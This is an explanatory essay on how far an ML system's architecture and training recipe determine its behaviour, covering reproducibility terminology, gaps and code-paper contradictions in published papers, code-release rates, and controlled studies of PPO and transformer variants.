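# Reproducing and auditing machine learning systems from their architecture and training recipe

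## From writing programs to describing how they are trained

Machine learning produces computer programs without anyone writing out the rules for the task. People choose a general form for the program, collect examples, and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does well on the examples. The most prominent of these programs are neural networks, which underlie today's chatbots, image classifiers and speech recognisers. Someone who wants to rebuild a network, or check its developer's claims about it, often has only a description of how the network is built, what data it was trained on and how the training went, without the finished network or the code that produced it. It is harder to tell how much such a description determines than it would be for ordinary software, partly because of how these programs are made.

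### A network of 4,192 numbers

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who once led Tesla's self-driving work, published a file of about 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a tiny language model. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". The program is short enough to examine in full. The model trains on a list of about 32,000 names and learns to predict the next letter of a name from the letters so far.

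The architecture is the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. The network in *microgpt* (The Daily Compress, 2026) uses 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for the start of a name. For each symbol, it looks up a row of 16 numbers and adds a second row of 16 numbers to it for the symbol's position. There are at most 16 positions. The result passes through a single layer, where a step called attention mixes in information from earlier letters. The network then assigns each of the 27 symbols a probability of coming next.

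The weights are the numbers that fill this structure. There are 4,192 of them: 27 × 16 = 432 in the symbol table, 16 × 16 = 256 in the position table, and 3,504 in the remaining steps. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

Training needs a measure of how useless. The loss is a single number that grows as predictions get worse, and for a language model it is usually the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that really came next:

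L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

microgpt starts with a loss of about 3.3, or log 27, which is the loss from assigning equal probability to each of 27 symbols. Training reduces the loss to about 2.37, which is still equivalent to assigning equal probability to each of about eleven symbols.

The optimiser is the rule that changes the weights to reduce the loss. In its simplest form, it computes the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and moves the weight a small distance in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w). The factor η is the learning rate. Microgpt uses a common refinement called Adam, which keeps running averages of past slopes and their squares and uses them to scale each weight's step. Microgpt trains for 1,000 steps, using one name per step. The learning rate, the number of steps and the width of 16 are hyperparameters,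 which are settings chosen by people rather than learned in training.

The training recipe also includes the seed, the number that starts the random generator. *The Illustrated MicroGPT* points to the line near the top of microgpt's file that sets it to 42. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the shuffled names. Training takes a thousand steps at one name each, which uses only about 3% of the list, so the order determines which thousand names the network learns from, and nearly all of them would be different with another seed.

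The training recipe consists of the stated data, objective, optimiser, settings and stages. A training run is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run.

### Dataset as source code

Karpathy's November 2017 essay *Software 2.0* describes how machine learning changes programming. In Software 1.0, his term for ordinary code, the programmer picks out a particular point in the space of possible programs by writing each line. In Software 2.0, people state a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples or winning at Go, and write a rough skeleton, the architecture, which defines a region of that space. They then use computing power to search the region for a program that works.

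He compares training to compiling. A compiler turns source code that people can read into a binary that a processor can execute. Here, the source code is the dataset and the architecture, training does the compiling, and the binary is the network with its weights filled in. Programming becomes work on data. When a network fails in some rare case, there is no faulty line to edit, so programmers add labelled examples of that case and train the network again.

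Karpathy restated this picture eight years later in nearly the same terms, with people specifying objectives and gradient descent (the downhill rule above) doing the search (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Wasted large language models* (2026), a study of the environmental cost of these systems, still relies on it to explain in what sense a language model is software at all. The picture seems right about where the labour goes, but the word "compile" makes it misleading about what a description of a system tells you.

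### What a compiler preserves

A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source program. The definition of the C language specifies what an addition or a loop does, so anyone can ask whether the compiled program does what the source prescribes. CompCert, a compiler that handles almost all of C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the executable code behaves exactly as the source program's semantics require. Most compilers lack such a proof, but any compiler whose output departs from the meaning of the source has a bug.

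Training has no standard of correctness like the one a compiler must meet. A list of 32,000 names does not define what a model trained on it must predict after the letters "qx". The loss function comes closest to such a standard, since it ranks every setting of the weights by how well it predicts the names in the list. But it does not define which loss is correct, and a measured loss of 2.37 covers only the names it was measured on. Karpathy claims as a benefit of the new kind of software that you can remove half of a network's channels, retrain, and get something that runs twice as fast and "works a bit worse", whereas a C compiler that made the same trade in its output would be broken.

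Safety engineers found early on that trained components are hard to specify. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines a formal specification as a precise mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Developers train such a component instead of programming it precisely because this question is hard to answer. The same paper rejects treating the training set as the specification, because a trained model is "correct by construction" on its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so completing the training verifies nothing. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as an open challenge how to identify the additional behaviours that training introduces and decide whether to accept them.

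Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that software engineers routinely work with weak or wrong specifications, and that machine learning worsens this old problem rather than creating a new one. They are surely right about requirements, the statements of what a system *ought* to do, since plenty of ordinary programs have no useful ones. But a reader can still work out from the text of a badly specified C program what it will do on a given input, whether or not anyone wanted that. The names and the architecture give the reader no comparable way to work out what a machine learning system will do.

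The training script is itself a program with a well-defined meaning. Running microgpt with seed 42 on the same list should produce the same weights, at least where the arithmetic behaves identically, which matters for auditing. But the script's instructions are roughly to start from given weights, take 1,000 steps toward lower loss, and keep the result. These instructions can determine which weights result without anyone knowing what those weights will do until they try them.

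*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) says that a deep learning model cannot be completely specified and recommends partial specifications, which are conditions that any correct model must meet. The architecture alone guarantees some of these conditions. For example, microgpt's 27 probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, but the architecture does not guarantee that the names it invents sound like names.

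### The code that remains

Karpathy keeps a few "1.0 programmers" on the team to maintain the training code and the tools around it, though the essay's title might suggest that hand-written code is on its way out. Boykis (2017) replied within weeks, arguing that the best way to understand software is still to know how it is written and to have the source. She noted that Karpathy makes his own students implement gradient descent from scratch. Karpathy's later projects somewhat support her argument. For example, his nanochat is a small but complete imitation of ChatGPT, with training, a chat interface and everything between, in about 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*).

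The code, which can be long, builds and trains the network but does not state what the network will do. For example, no line of microgpt contains a rule about vowels or how names end. Running the same 200 lines on a list of towns instead of names produces a different program.

Published papers often fail to convey even the part of a system that code does settle. When Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, the transformer, the attention-based architecture behind microgpt and nearly all large language models, was five years old. The two DeepMind researchers could find no published pseudocode (an exact, compact statement of an algorithm for human readers) for any variant of it. They complained of papers over 100 pages long with only a few lines of informal prose on the model itself. The usual defence is that most models are small variations on a known design, so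 a reference and a list of changes are enough. They answered that this works only if the paper describes its changes precisely, a precise description of the original exists, and the paper points to it, and that most papers fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Their evidence for "most" is the impression of two experienced readers; they counted nothing. Their demonstration that the job is feasible is stronger. The whole of a GPT-style transformer, including training and use, fits in under 50 lines of their pseudocode, against 2,000 for a self-contained implementation in C. Attention for a single letter takes five. The current letter's vector e gives a query q = W_q e + b_q, and similar formulas turn each letter in the context into a key kₜ and a value vₜ. Then

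αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

where d is the length of the query, and the output is the weighted sum Σ αₜvₜ. Nothing here is vague. Yet W_q appears only as a symbol with a stated shape, so a reader could know the architecture perfectly and not know one of the numbers in it.

Phuong and Hutter also argue that such a statement is still needed when the source code is released. Boilerplate and optimisations obscure the algorithm in real code, and turning that code into pseudocode can expose errors in the implementation, as it did in an earlier paper they cite. For the standard transformer, the gap between working code and a readable algorithm has since closed. *Simple pseudocode for transformer decoding a la GPT* is meant to be simpler than their version, and microgpt is short enough to read in one sitting.

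### Four levels of description

Microgpt can stand for any trained system here, because there are four different things a person might hand over as "the model".

The code is the 200 lines, which run when given the list of names. The recipe, as a paper would print it, is a one-layer transformer of width 16 with four attention heads, trained with Adam for 1,000 steps on 32,000 names, with the learning rate falling linearly. It omits the starting learning rate, the spread of the initial weights and the seed, so many different programs would satisfy it. The weights are the 4,192 numbers. Together with the architecture they determine what the network computes, but they don't record the data or the steps that produced them. Observed behaviour is what people see when they use the result, such as the invented names and the loss on names held back from training, and it is always a sample of what the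 model does. For large language models it also depends on the prompt, which Karpathy also calls source code, under the label "Software 3.0", in a talk that Trencseni (2025) summarises in *Karpathy*.

These levels do not match up one to one. A single recipe can lead to many sets of weights. Different weights can also compute the same function. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, reorders the numbers in the weight file but in theory leaves the network's output unchanged. Comparing the weight files would then show a difference that no user could detect. Testing on a few hundred inputs, however, could miss a real difference.

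### What "the same system" can mean

Anyone who claims to have rebuilt a system has to say in what respect it is the same, and people mean at least four things by "the same".

The strictest standard of reproduction requires every weight to match its counterpart down to the last binary digit. In *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), the National Academies expect "near bitwise agreement" in many cases when someone repeats a computation with the original data and code. Training runs on large machines often don't meet that standard because of rounding in floating-point arithmetic.

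The next kind of reproducibility requires the same answer to each input. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, call this outcome reproducibility. For an image classifier, it means that every test image gets the same label as it did originally. Nobody can check this unless the original authors published the label for each image, and Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 count in which only 4% of AI studies published their outcomes.

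Most people instead check whether the reproduced system gets the same score, which is a much weaker test. Two classifiers that each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly have identical accuracy, but if their 100 mistakes each don't overlap, they disagree on 200 images.

Finally, a reproduction can reach the same scientific conclusion. Gundersen and colleagues give the example of a 1998 comparison of two kinds of network on handwritten digits. Someone who reprograms both today will get different labels and somewhat different error rates, but if the convolutional network still beats the dense one under the original analysis, the finding holds. They call this analysis reproducibility. When a *different* analysis, such as one using another measure of accuracy, supports the same conclusion, they call it interpretation reproducibility. Reproducing the conclusion may matter most for science, but it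 concerns a method, so an auditor learns very little from it about the particular weights a company has deployed.

### Rerun and independent reproduction

A rerun repeats a result by running the original authors' code on their data. An independent reproduction obtains the result from the paper's description, without that code. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same idea in the work of Edward Raff, who considers a paper independently reproducible if a fresh implementation gives a statistically similar outcome.

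Researchers have long disagreed about whether a rerun of the original code or an independent reproduction is the better test, and *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the history of the dispute. In the early 1990s the geophysicist Jon Claerbout wanted colleagues to be able to regenerate a paper's figures with a single command. The statistician David Donoho agreed, and wrote with a co-author that an article about computational science is only advertising for the scholarship, which consists of the software and instructions that made the figures. Donoho and later co-authors also argued against making reimplementation the standard, because if the new result doesn't match, the only way to find out why is to compare the two sets of code and data in detail. Gundersen and colleagues report Chris Drummond's opposing view that a repetition has more power the more it differs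 from the original. Both arguments are sound. A rerun repeats any bug in the original code, while an independent reproduction often fails, and the failure doesn't show whether the claim was false, the description was incomplete or the newcomer was careless.

The official vocabulary is inconsistent. Barba sorts the literature into authors who do not distinguish "reproduce" from "replicate", authors who use "reproduce" for the rerun, and authors who use "replicate" for it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, has held both of the last two positions. It adopted one in 2016, and ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announces that it exchanged the two definitions to agree with other sciences. Its page for the superseded version, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), now has the heading "different experimental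 setup" above a definition that involves the author's own artifacts.

| Usage | Running the authors' code and data again | Doing it afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout, Donoho and followers | reproducible research | replication (new data) |
| Drummond, 2009 | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, 2016 | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |
| National Academies, 2019 | reproducibility | replicability (new data) |
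| Gundersen and colleagues | reproducibility, type R4 | reproducibility, type R1 or R3 |

In the last row, R1 means that the original authors shared only text, R3 text and data, and R4 text, data and code. This scheme covers the common machine learning case of using the same public dataset with newly written code. The National Academies' definitions do not cover that case, because their "reproducibility" requires the original code and their "replicability" requires new data.

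## What a published recipe states and what it leaves out

Anyone who attempts an independent reproduction has only the description to work from. Papers often describe a language model in one line, such as "a 12-layer transformer of width 768 with a 50,257-token vocabulary and 1,024 positions." (Tokens are short pieces of text, often whole words; microgpt uses single letters instead.) This line fits the smallest version of GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). A simple way to test how exact the line is would be to count the weights, or parameters, that it implies.

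### Counting to 124 million

The token table holds 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which makes 38,597,376. The position table holds 1,024 × 768 = 786,432.

Each of the 12 layers has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention needs four square grids of 768 × 768 numbers, for the queries, the keys, the values and the output that combines them, and each grid comes with 768 added constants called biases:

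4 × (768² + 768) = 2,362,368

The feed-forward step stretches the vector to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it back to 768:

2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768 = 4,722,432

Each layer also normalises its vector twice, rescaling the numbers to a standard range, which takes another 3,072 weights. Each layer therefore has 7,087,872 weights, and the twelve together have 85,054,464. A last normalisation after the final layer adds 1,536, bringing the total to 124,439,808.

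The network needs an output table, the same size as its input table, to turn its final vector into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses one table for both, which is called tying. A builder who doesn't tie the tables adds 38,597,376 weights, for a total of 163,037,184, nearly a third more than with tying. Both versions fit the description of a 12-layer transformer of width 768 with a 50,257-token vocabulary and 1,024 positions.

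The count also relied on facts that the line doesn't contain. An experienced reader would probably guess the figure of 3,072, because it is the customary four times the width. The zeromodels page for its version of GPT-2 in the Keras programming library lists several more: learned position embeddings, normalisation before each step rather than after it, a particular activation function (the curve that the feed-forward step applies between stretching and shrinking), and the tied output. Counting is easy to get wrong even for people who have the network itself. OpenAI first gave the size of this model as 117 million and later said it had miscounted.

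| Choice | GPT-2 | An alternative | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output table | tied to the input table | separate | +38,597,376 |
| Feed-forward width | 3,072 | 1,536 | −28,329,984 |
| Positions | learned table | fixed formula | −786,432 |
| Biases in attention and feed-forward steps | present | absent | −82,944 |
| Attention heads (calculations run side by side in a layer) | 12 of size 64 | 6 of size 128 | none |
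| Activation function | GELU | ReLU | none |

The last two rows show that a matching parameter count does not prove a matching architecture. The networks with 12 heads and 6 heads have exactly the same number of weights but use them to compute different things.

### What the builder still has to decide

The parameter count doesn't reflect any of the decisions about training. For example, each of the 124 million weights needs a starting value, usually drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero, and someone has to choose the curve's width and whether to use the same width for every layer.

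A published vocabulary size gives the number of tokens but doesn't identify them. GPT-2's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding. It starts from the 256 possible bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. After 50,000 merges, and with one marker for the end of a document, it has 50,257 symbols. A builder who runs the same procedure on different text gets a vocabulary of the same size that splits words in different places. The losses of the two models are then not comparable, because each is an average per token and the tokens differ.

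Azure's *gpt2-large*, the page for a larger version of the model in Microsoft's catalogue, describes how OpenAI built the training set, WebText. OpenAI collected the pages behind outbound Reddit links that had received at least 3 karma (the site's tally of votes), removed everything from Wikipedia, and ended with 40 GB of text. This is fairly informative for a data recipe, but the rule alone doesn't determine a dataset. Someone who applies it must also choose a date on which to read the votes, a way to extract the article from the menus and adverts around it, and a test for duplicate pages. Many of the links will have stopped working since. OpenAI didn't release WebText, so nobody outside the company can compare their own version with the original.

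The builder cuts the text into windows of up to 1,024 tokens and must decide whether a window can cross a document boundary. The optimiser takes a batch of windows at each step, so the builder also sets the batch size and the order of the windows. Adam has at least three settings besides the learning rate: the decay rates of its two running averages and a small constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate typically rises over the early steps and then falls, so the builder needs its peak, the length of the rise, the shape of the fall and the final value. Training can end after a set number of steps or when the loss on held-out text stops improving, and in the second case the builder must also choose which checkpoint to keep.

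A good paper states many of these details, perhaps in an appendix, and readers can infer others from the field's conventions. An omitted detail may or may not affect the result.

### Half-specified requirements

The largest attempt to measure these omissions comes from Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. They used PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce research papers. Each paper has an expert rubric that breaks the reproduction into small requirements, such as implementing a particular component or running a particular experiment. For 23 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Liu and colleagues checked whether the paper's PDF gave all, some or none of the information needed to meet each of the 8,921 requirements.

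| Type of requirement | Number | Fully specified | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running it | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

Papers rarely leave out a requirement entirely. Usually they mention it but don't give enough detail to carry it out. The median paper fully specifies 45.3% of its requirements, almost the same as the pooled figure, so there is little sign that the pooled figure is distorted by the one paper, on neural networks for physics equations, that supplies a seventh of all the requirements. Requirements for obtaining the data are by far the least well specified, with 5.4% fully specified and 25.5% not addressed. For evaluation, 30.0% of requirements are fully specified, because papers tend to name their metric without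 explaining how they computed it.

Missing hyperparameters make up 26.2% of the gaps, vague descriptions 21.9%, and details that the paper leaves to a cited source 13.4%. The table lists about 9,700 gaps across some 4,900 incomplete requirements, an average of about two each, so these percentages are not shares of requirements. If no requirement got the hyperparameter label twice, 2,558 of the incomplete requirements, a little over half, are missing at least one hyperparameter.

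Experts wrote the requirements, but a large language model did the labelling. For each requirement, the model was given an excerpt from the PDF and had to cite the passage behind its decision and rate its own confidence, which was high in 64% of cases. An excerpt can also miss a value given elsewhere in the paper, and each such miss would be counted as a gap in the paper. Liu and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since a large gap strengthens their proposal to replace the paper with a structured package of claims, code, failed attempts and raw results. I would not rely on the decimal places, but it would take a great many labelling errors to turn 45% into something like 90%.

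The definition of a gap probably matters more than the labeller's mistakes. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of research ideas, has much more forgiving rules. Its annotators normally record no gap when a paper explains how a setting was tuned but omits the final value, and they don't record one for a missing batch size when it is just a standard training parameter. Under those rules, many of the missing hyperparameters would presumably no longer count as gaps. Both conventions are defensible. A competent engineer can find a workable batch size by trial, but someone who wants to rebuild the particular network in the paper, rather than one that merely works as well, needs the stricter count.

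Released code fills in some of what the paper leaves out. Liu and colleagues gave an AI agent the paper and its public code for each of the same 23 papers, then asked about implementation and configuration details. The agent scored 67.8%, compared with 92.6% when they reorganised the material into their package. Much of the missing information was therefore in the code but hard to find, and some was in neither the paper nor the code.

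### When the paper and the code disagree

Code can also contradict the paper. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases of this from 72 papers. The researchers searched 10,636 complaints and questions that users had posted about 1,890 research repositories on GitHub, along with 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. Language models picked out candidates, and the researchers filtered them by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked each remaining candidate against the paper and the code, and a human decided where the two models disagreed. The same two models had also picked the candidates from the reports.

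A discrepancy counts only if the method in the paper meaningfully conflicts with the method in the code. In 55% of the cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the rest, the code either contains an important component that the paper never mentions or lacks a step that the paper describes. One paper, for instance, describes adjusting a layer's output f by computing σ∘f + μ, where two small networks produce σ and μ. The code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As a result, σ can only shrink a signal, whereas the paper's formula would also let it double the signal or flip its sign.

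Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest innocent causes: different people write the paper and the code, the writers simplify the text for readability, or someone updates the code and forgets to update the manuscript. Some of the repositories are reimplementations by outsiders, so not every case reflects on the original authors.

The 92 cases can't be read as a rate, because they come from places where people go to report problems. A closer look at 20 of the papers gives some idea of how much such reports miss. The researchers checked by hand the extra discrepancies that three language models claimed to find in these papers. Adding the genuine ones to those already in the dataset gave 129, or more than six per paper. The average paper may well have fewer, since these papers were in the dataset because they had at least one discrepancy. The list is also unlikely to be complete. The best of 22 models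 tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 46.7% of the 92 real cases, though newer models have since succeeded both. The hardest cases, for human readers as well as models, are steps in the code that the paper doesn't mention. A checker can look in the code for a step the paper describes, but has to notice an unmentioned one among thousands of lines that no paper would be expected to mention.

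*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled papers with released code from the ICML 2026 Spotlight papers, a selected group of accepted work. It kept 36 after excluding those with unavailable materials, excessive computing needs or a dependence on closed models. AI agents then identified what each paper required, found the code that was supposed to do it, and compared the two without running anything. They recorded a contradiction only where the code conflicted with an explicit statement in the paper.

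The agents found 238 contradictions, affecting 669 of the individual results in the papers' main tables. Hyperparameters and training objectives account for 41 each, data for 40, architecture for 33 and evaluation procedure for 30. The rest fall under training procedure, metrics and a few smaller groups. The agents separately recorded 44 missing implementations and 11 cases where the paper did not give the relevant detail.

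*Manifold-Aware Perturbations* gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but its released code uses 10⁻³. The larger value appears in the main program, the training scripts and 171 saved configuration files, so it doesn't look like a stray default, though this doesn't prove which value produced the published numbers. Another paper describes its training objective as a distance, but its code squares that distance. The gradient of ‖x‖ has the same length for any nonzero error x, while the gradient of ‖x‖² is 2x and grows with the error, so squaring gives the worst predictions more influence on training.

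Wang and colleagues rightly warn that these findings are not human-validated error rates, and that agents also assigned the seriousness ratings (73 findings were rated "high"). They are also right not to infer that a mismatch affects accuracy, which would take a controlled comparison. Anyone can check the two examples by looking up the lines in question, but the total of 238 depends on agents that may have misread some papers or some code. That total averages 6.6 per paper, close to the figure from the 20 papers above, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because the two counts cover different things. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude mismatched default settings when a user can configure the code to match the paper, and they include omissions, which the 238 leave out.

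Incomplete code is a more common problem than contradictory code. For the same 36 papers, Wang and colleagues had five people rerun the experiments from the released repositories, with help from coding agents. They confirmed 1,029 of 1,463 results, or 70.3%. Another 183 produced incompatible numbers, 65 needed more computing power or access than the group had, and 186 could not be run because of missing files, incompatible software or defects in the code. One paper about optimisers had released its optimiser but not the program that trained and evaluated GPT-2 with it for one of the tables. An agent had to add 6,346 lines to run that experiment and others. For a paper called HELIX, the current repository had the wrong architecture, batch size and learning rate, but an agent found a version matching the paper's architecture in an older revision of the same repository.

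### How many authors share anything

All of this concerns papers that come with code. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) estimated how many do among 55,377 papers from leading conferences in machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and computer vision (CVPR and ICCV). They used a program to extract every link from each PDF and a small language model to choose the one most likely to lead to the paper's code. The program then tried to download the code, and they used the model to assess whether the repository contained training code, test code (which runs a finished model) and weights.

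The table gives their counts as percentages of accepted papers. The first number in each cell is the percentage with training or test code, and the second is the percentage with weights.

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39.1 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 31.5 | 45.7 / 28.8 | 46.2 / 29.2 | 44.1 / 26.0 |
| ICCV (odd years only) | 42.1 / 28.1 | – | 47.9 / 30.0 | – | 41.0 / 25.4 |
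| ICLR | 47.7 / 19.3 | 52.2 / 21.6 | 52.0 / 21.5 | 52.2 / 21.6 | 51.3 / 21.9 |
| ICML | 31.3 / 10.8 | 40.1 / 12.3 | 41.8 / 13.9 | 43.7 / 15.6 | 44.5 / 15.9 |
| NeurIPS | 38.4 / 14.1 | 38.2 / 15.3 | 46.3 / 17.2 | 50.9 / 21.0 | 49.3 / 16.7 |

The field's main conferences accepted 18,029 papers in 2025. Of these, 8,432 had some code and 3,682 had weights, so more than half had no code for outsiders to run and about four in five had no trained model to examine.

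Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts show that code sharing fell only slightly between 2024 and 2025, from 48.4% to 47.8% across the four conferences that met in both years. Including ICCV, which has a low share and didn't meet in 2024, lowers the 2025 figure to 46.8%. The paper reports a marked decline at all five conferences, but the share rose slightly at ICML and fell at the other four, and most of the changes are small.

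The figures for training code, which someone following a recipe needs, support their argument better. The share of papers that include it fell from 44.9% to 39.7% across those four conferences, with a decrease at each one. NeurIPS had the largest drop, from 47.1% to 36.4%. However, the number of NeurIPS papers without any links went from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, which suggests that something about the PDFs changed and may have affected how well the program found the right link.

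The measurement is rough. The researchers adjusted their instructions to the language model until its answers matched a human reading of 100 papers, so its agreement on those papers isn't an independent test of its accuracy. They think the measurement slightly overestimates sharing, and they give no error bars. A five-point drop in training code sharing is probably real, but a drop of half a point could easily be noise.

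### Why authors withhold code

Hicsonmez and colleagues list three common reasons for not releasing code, based on their own experience rather than a survey: there is no time to clean it up, the person who wrote it has left, or the company won't allow a release because of legal, security or competitive concerns. They are unsympathetic to the first two, arguing that if the code is a mess, the results may be too, and that cleaning it up is part of the job, even for an intern.

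A paper can contain enough information for a skilled team to reimplement the work, but only after months of trial and error. Such papers are likely to be common if fewer than half of the requirements in a typical paper are fully specified. They complicate one argument against company secrecy, which is that a paper either contains enough information for others to reimplement the work, so secrecy delays them only briefly, or doesn't, and so has little scientific value. A lead of some months may be exactly what the company wants to protect.

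Papers that release code have more than twice as many citations on average, which suggests that authors benefit from releasing it. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. Well-funded groups working on popular topics might both share more code and attract more citations.

### Checking logs and metrics instead

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will make code compulsory, so they propose that reviewers check two things that authors can provide more easily. The first is the log of each main experiment, which most training software already records. It would have to include the dataset and model sizes, the computing power used, the training settings, the loss throughout the run and the final scores. A reviewer can compare these with the paper and with one another. For example, the number of passes over the data should equal the number of steps times the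 batch size, divided by the number of examples, and a mismatch may mean that the authors trained on more data than they reported. Including the training settings would also help with missing hyperparameters, which were the largest kind of gap in the PaperBench papers.

For the metrics, authors would submit the model's predictions and the script that turns them into a score, and a reviewer would run it. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a simple script and between 45 minutes and an hour for a long one. The conference would then publish a rating next to the paper, such as "consistent with paper" or "inconclusive". Authors with a good reason, such as private data, could ask for an exemption.

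The scheme seems easy enough to try, and it would catch honest mistakes such as a number copied wrongly into a table. It would be much less effective against deliberate cheating, as its proposers admit. An author can forge a file of predictions, or provide a genuine log from a model secretly trained on the test questions.

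## Unstated details that change the result

A detail missing from a paper is harmless if every sensible choice for it gives the same result. Testing this takes a controlled experiment, in which someone retrains the system with only that detail changed. Counting the missing details isn't enough. The best-known early experiments of this kind come from reinforcement learning.

### The additions in PPO's code

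In reinforcement learning, a network called the policy chooses actions, an environment returns a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more probable. The data describe only the policy that collected them, so an update is reliable only if the new policy stays close to the old one. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) enforces this with an explicit limit on the average distance between the two policies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017) is a cheaper successor. It takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

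min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than expected. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. PPO tended to earn more reward than TRPO, and most people credited the clipping.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, rescales observations, uses a special scheme to initialize the weights, and lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks. Almost none of the additions are specific to PPO, so the researchers could test TRPO with them as well as PPO without them. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination on three simulated walking and hopping robots.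 The table gives the average reward.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points, but removing the additions cuts that lead by 371. Removing them eliminates the whole lead on Walker2d and 60% of it on Humanoid. TRPO with the additions beats standard PPO on Humanoid by 224 points.

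Engstrom and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter significantly once the additions are held fixed. The gap of 224 between the two algorithms on Humanoid is well outside their 95% intervals, and PPO's lead of 242 over the improved TRPO on Walker2d is just outside them. But much of the improvement that people had credited to clipping clearly came from the additions.

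They also switched clipping off, by setting ε to 10³², and searched for the additions that worked best without it. This version matched standard PPO within the margin of error on Hopper and Humanoid but scored lower on Walker2d, with 2,867 against 3,292. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two versions as indistinguishable, but that is true on only two of the three tasks.

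The same survey describes later work on PPO. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents and traced most of the variation to rescaled observations, the special initial weights and the falling learning rate. Huang and colleagues listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games. Among these, the survey highlights how the code handles a practice episode that reaches its time limit, which few people would think to write down. Future reward is zero after a robot falls over but not when time runs out while it is still walking, so code that enters zero in both cases corrupts the estimates around every time limit.

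### Transformer changes in a shared codebase

If unstated details produce many of the gains that papers report, those gains should vanish when other people rebuild the methods in a common setting. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried this with proposed improvements to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They started from a baseline of 223 million parameters, reimplemented each change in one codebase, and kept the hyperparameters fixed, except that a few variants used a different optimiser. They tried to match the baseline's parameter count or computation. They trained each model on web text for 524,288 steps, then fine-tuned it on three language tasks. They also trained each design separately to translate English into German.

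Of the 51 variants in the main table, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Some of these needed more parameters or ran more slowly. The best, the Switch Transformer, reached 1.758 with 1.1 billion parameters, only some of which it uses at each step. Others were small changes, such as a new activation function, or were first developed in the same codebase. Most of the more ambitious redesigns did worse than the baseline.

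Bugs in the new implementations could have made some designs lose to the baseline, so the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct. Poor tuning could also have been the cause, so the researchers tried 25 more configurations of one losing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first loss of 2.40. The best reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 at the same point in training.

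Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements often fail to transfer between implementations, perhaps because they depend on details of the original code. The success of methods developed in their own codebase fits this explanation but isn't strong evidence for it. People who develop a method in a codebase usually also test it there on similar tasks, so the tasks may explain the success just as well.

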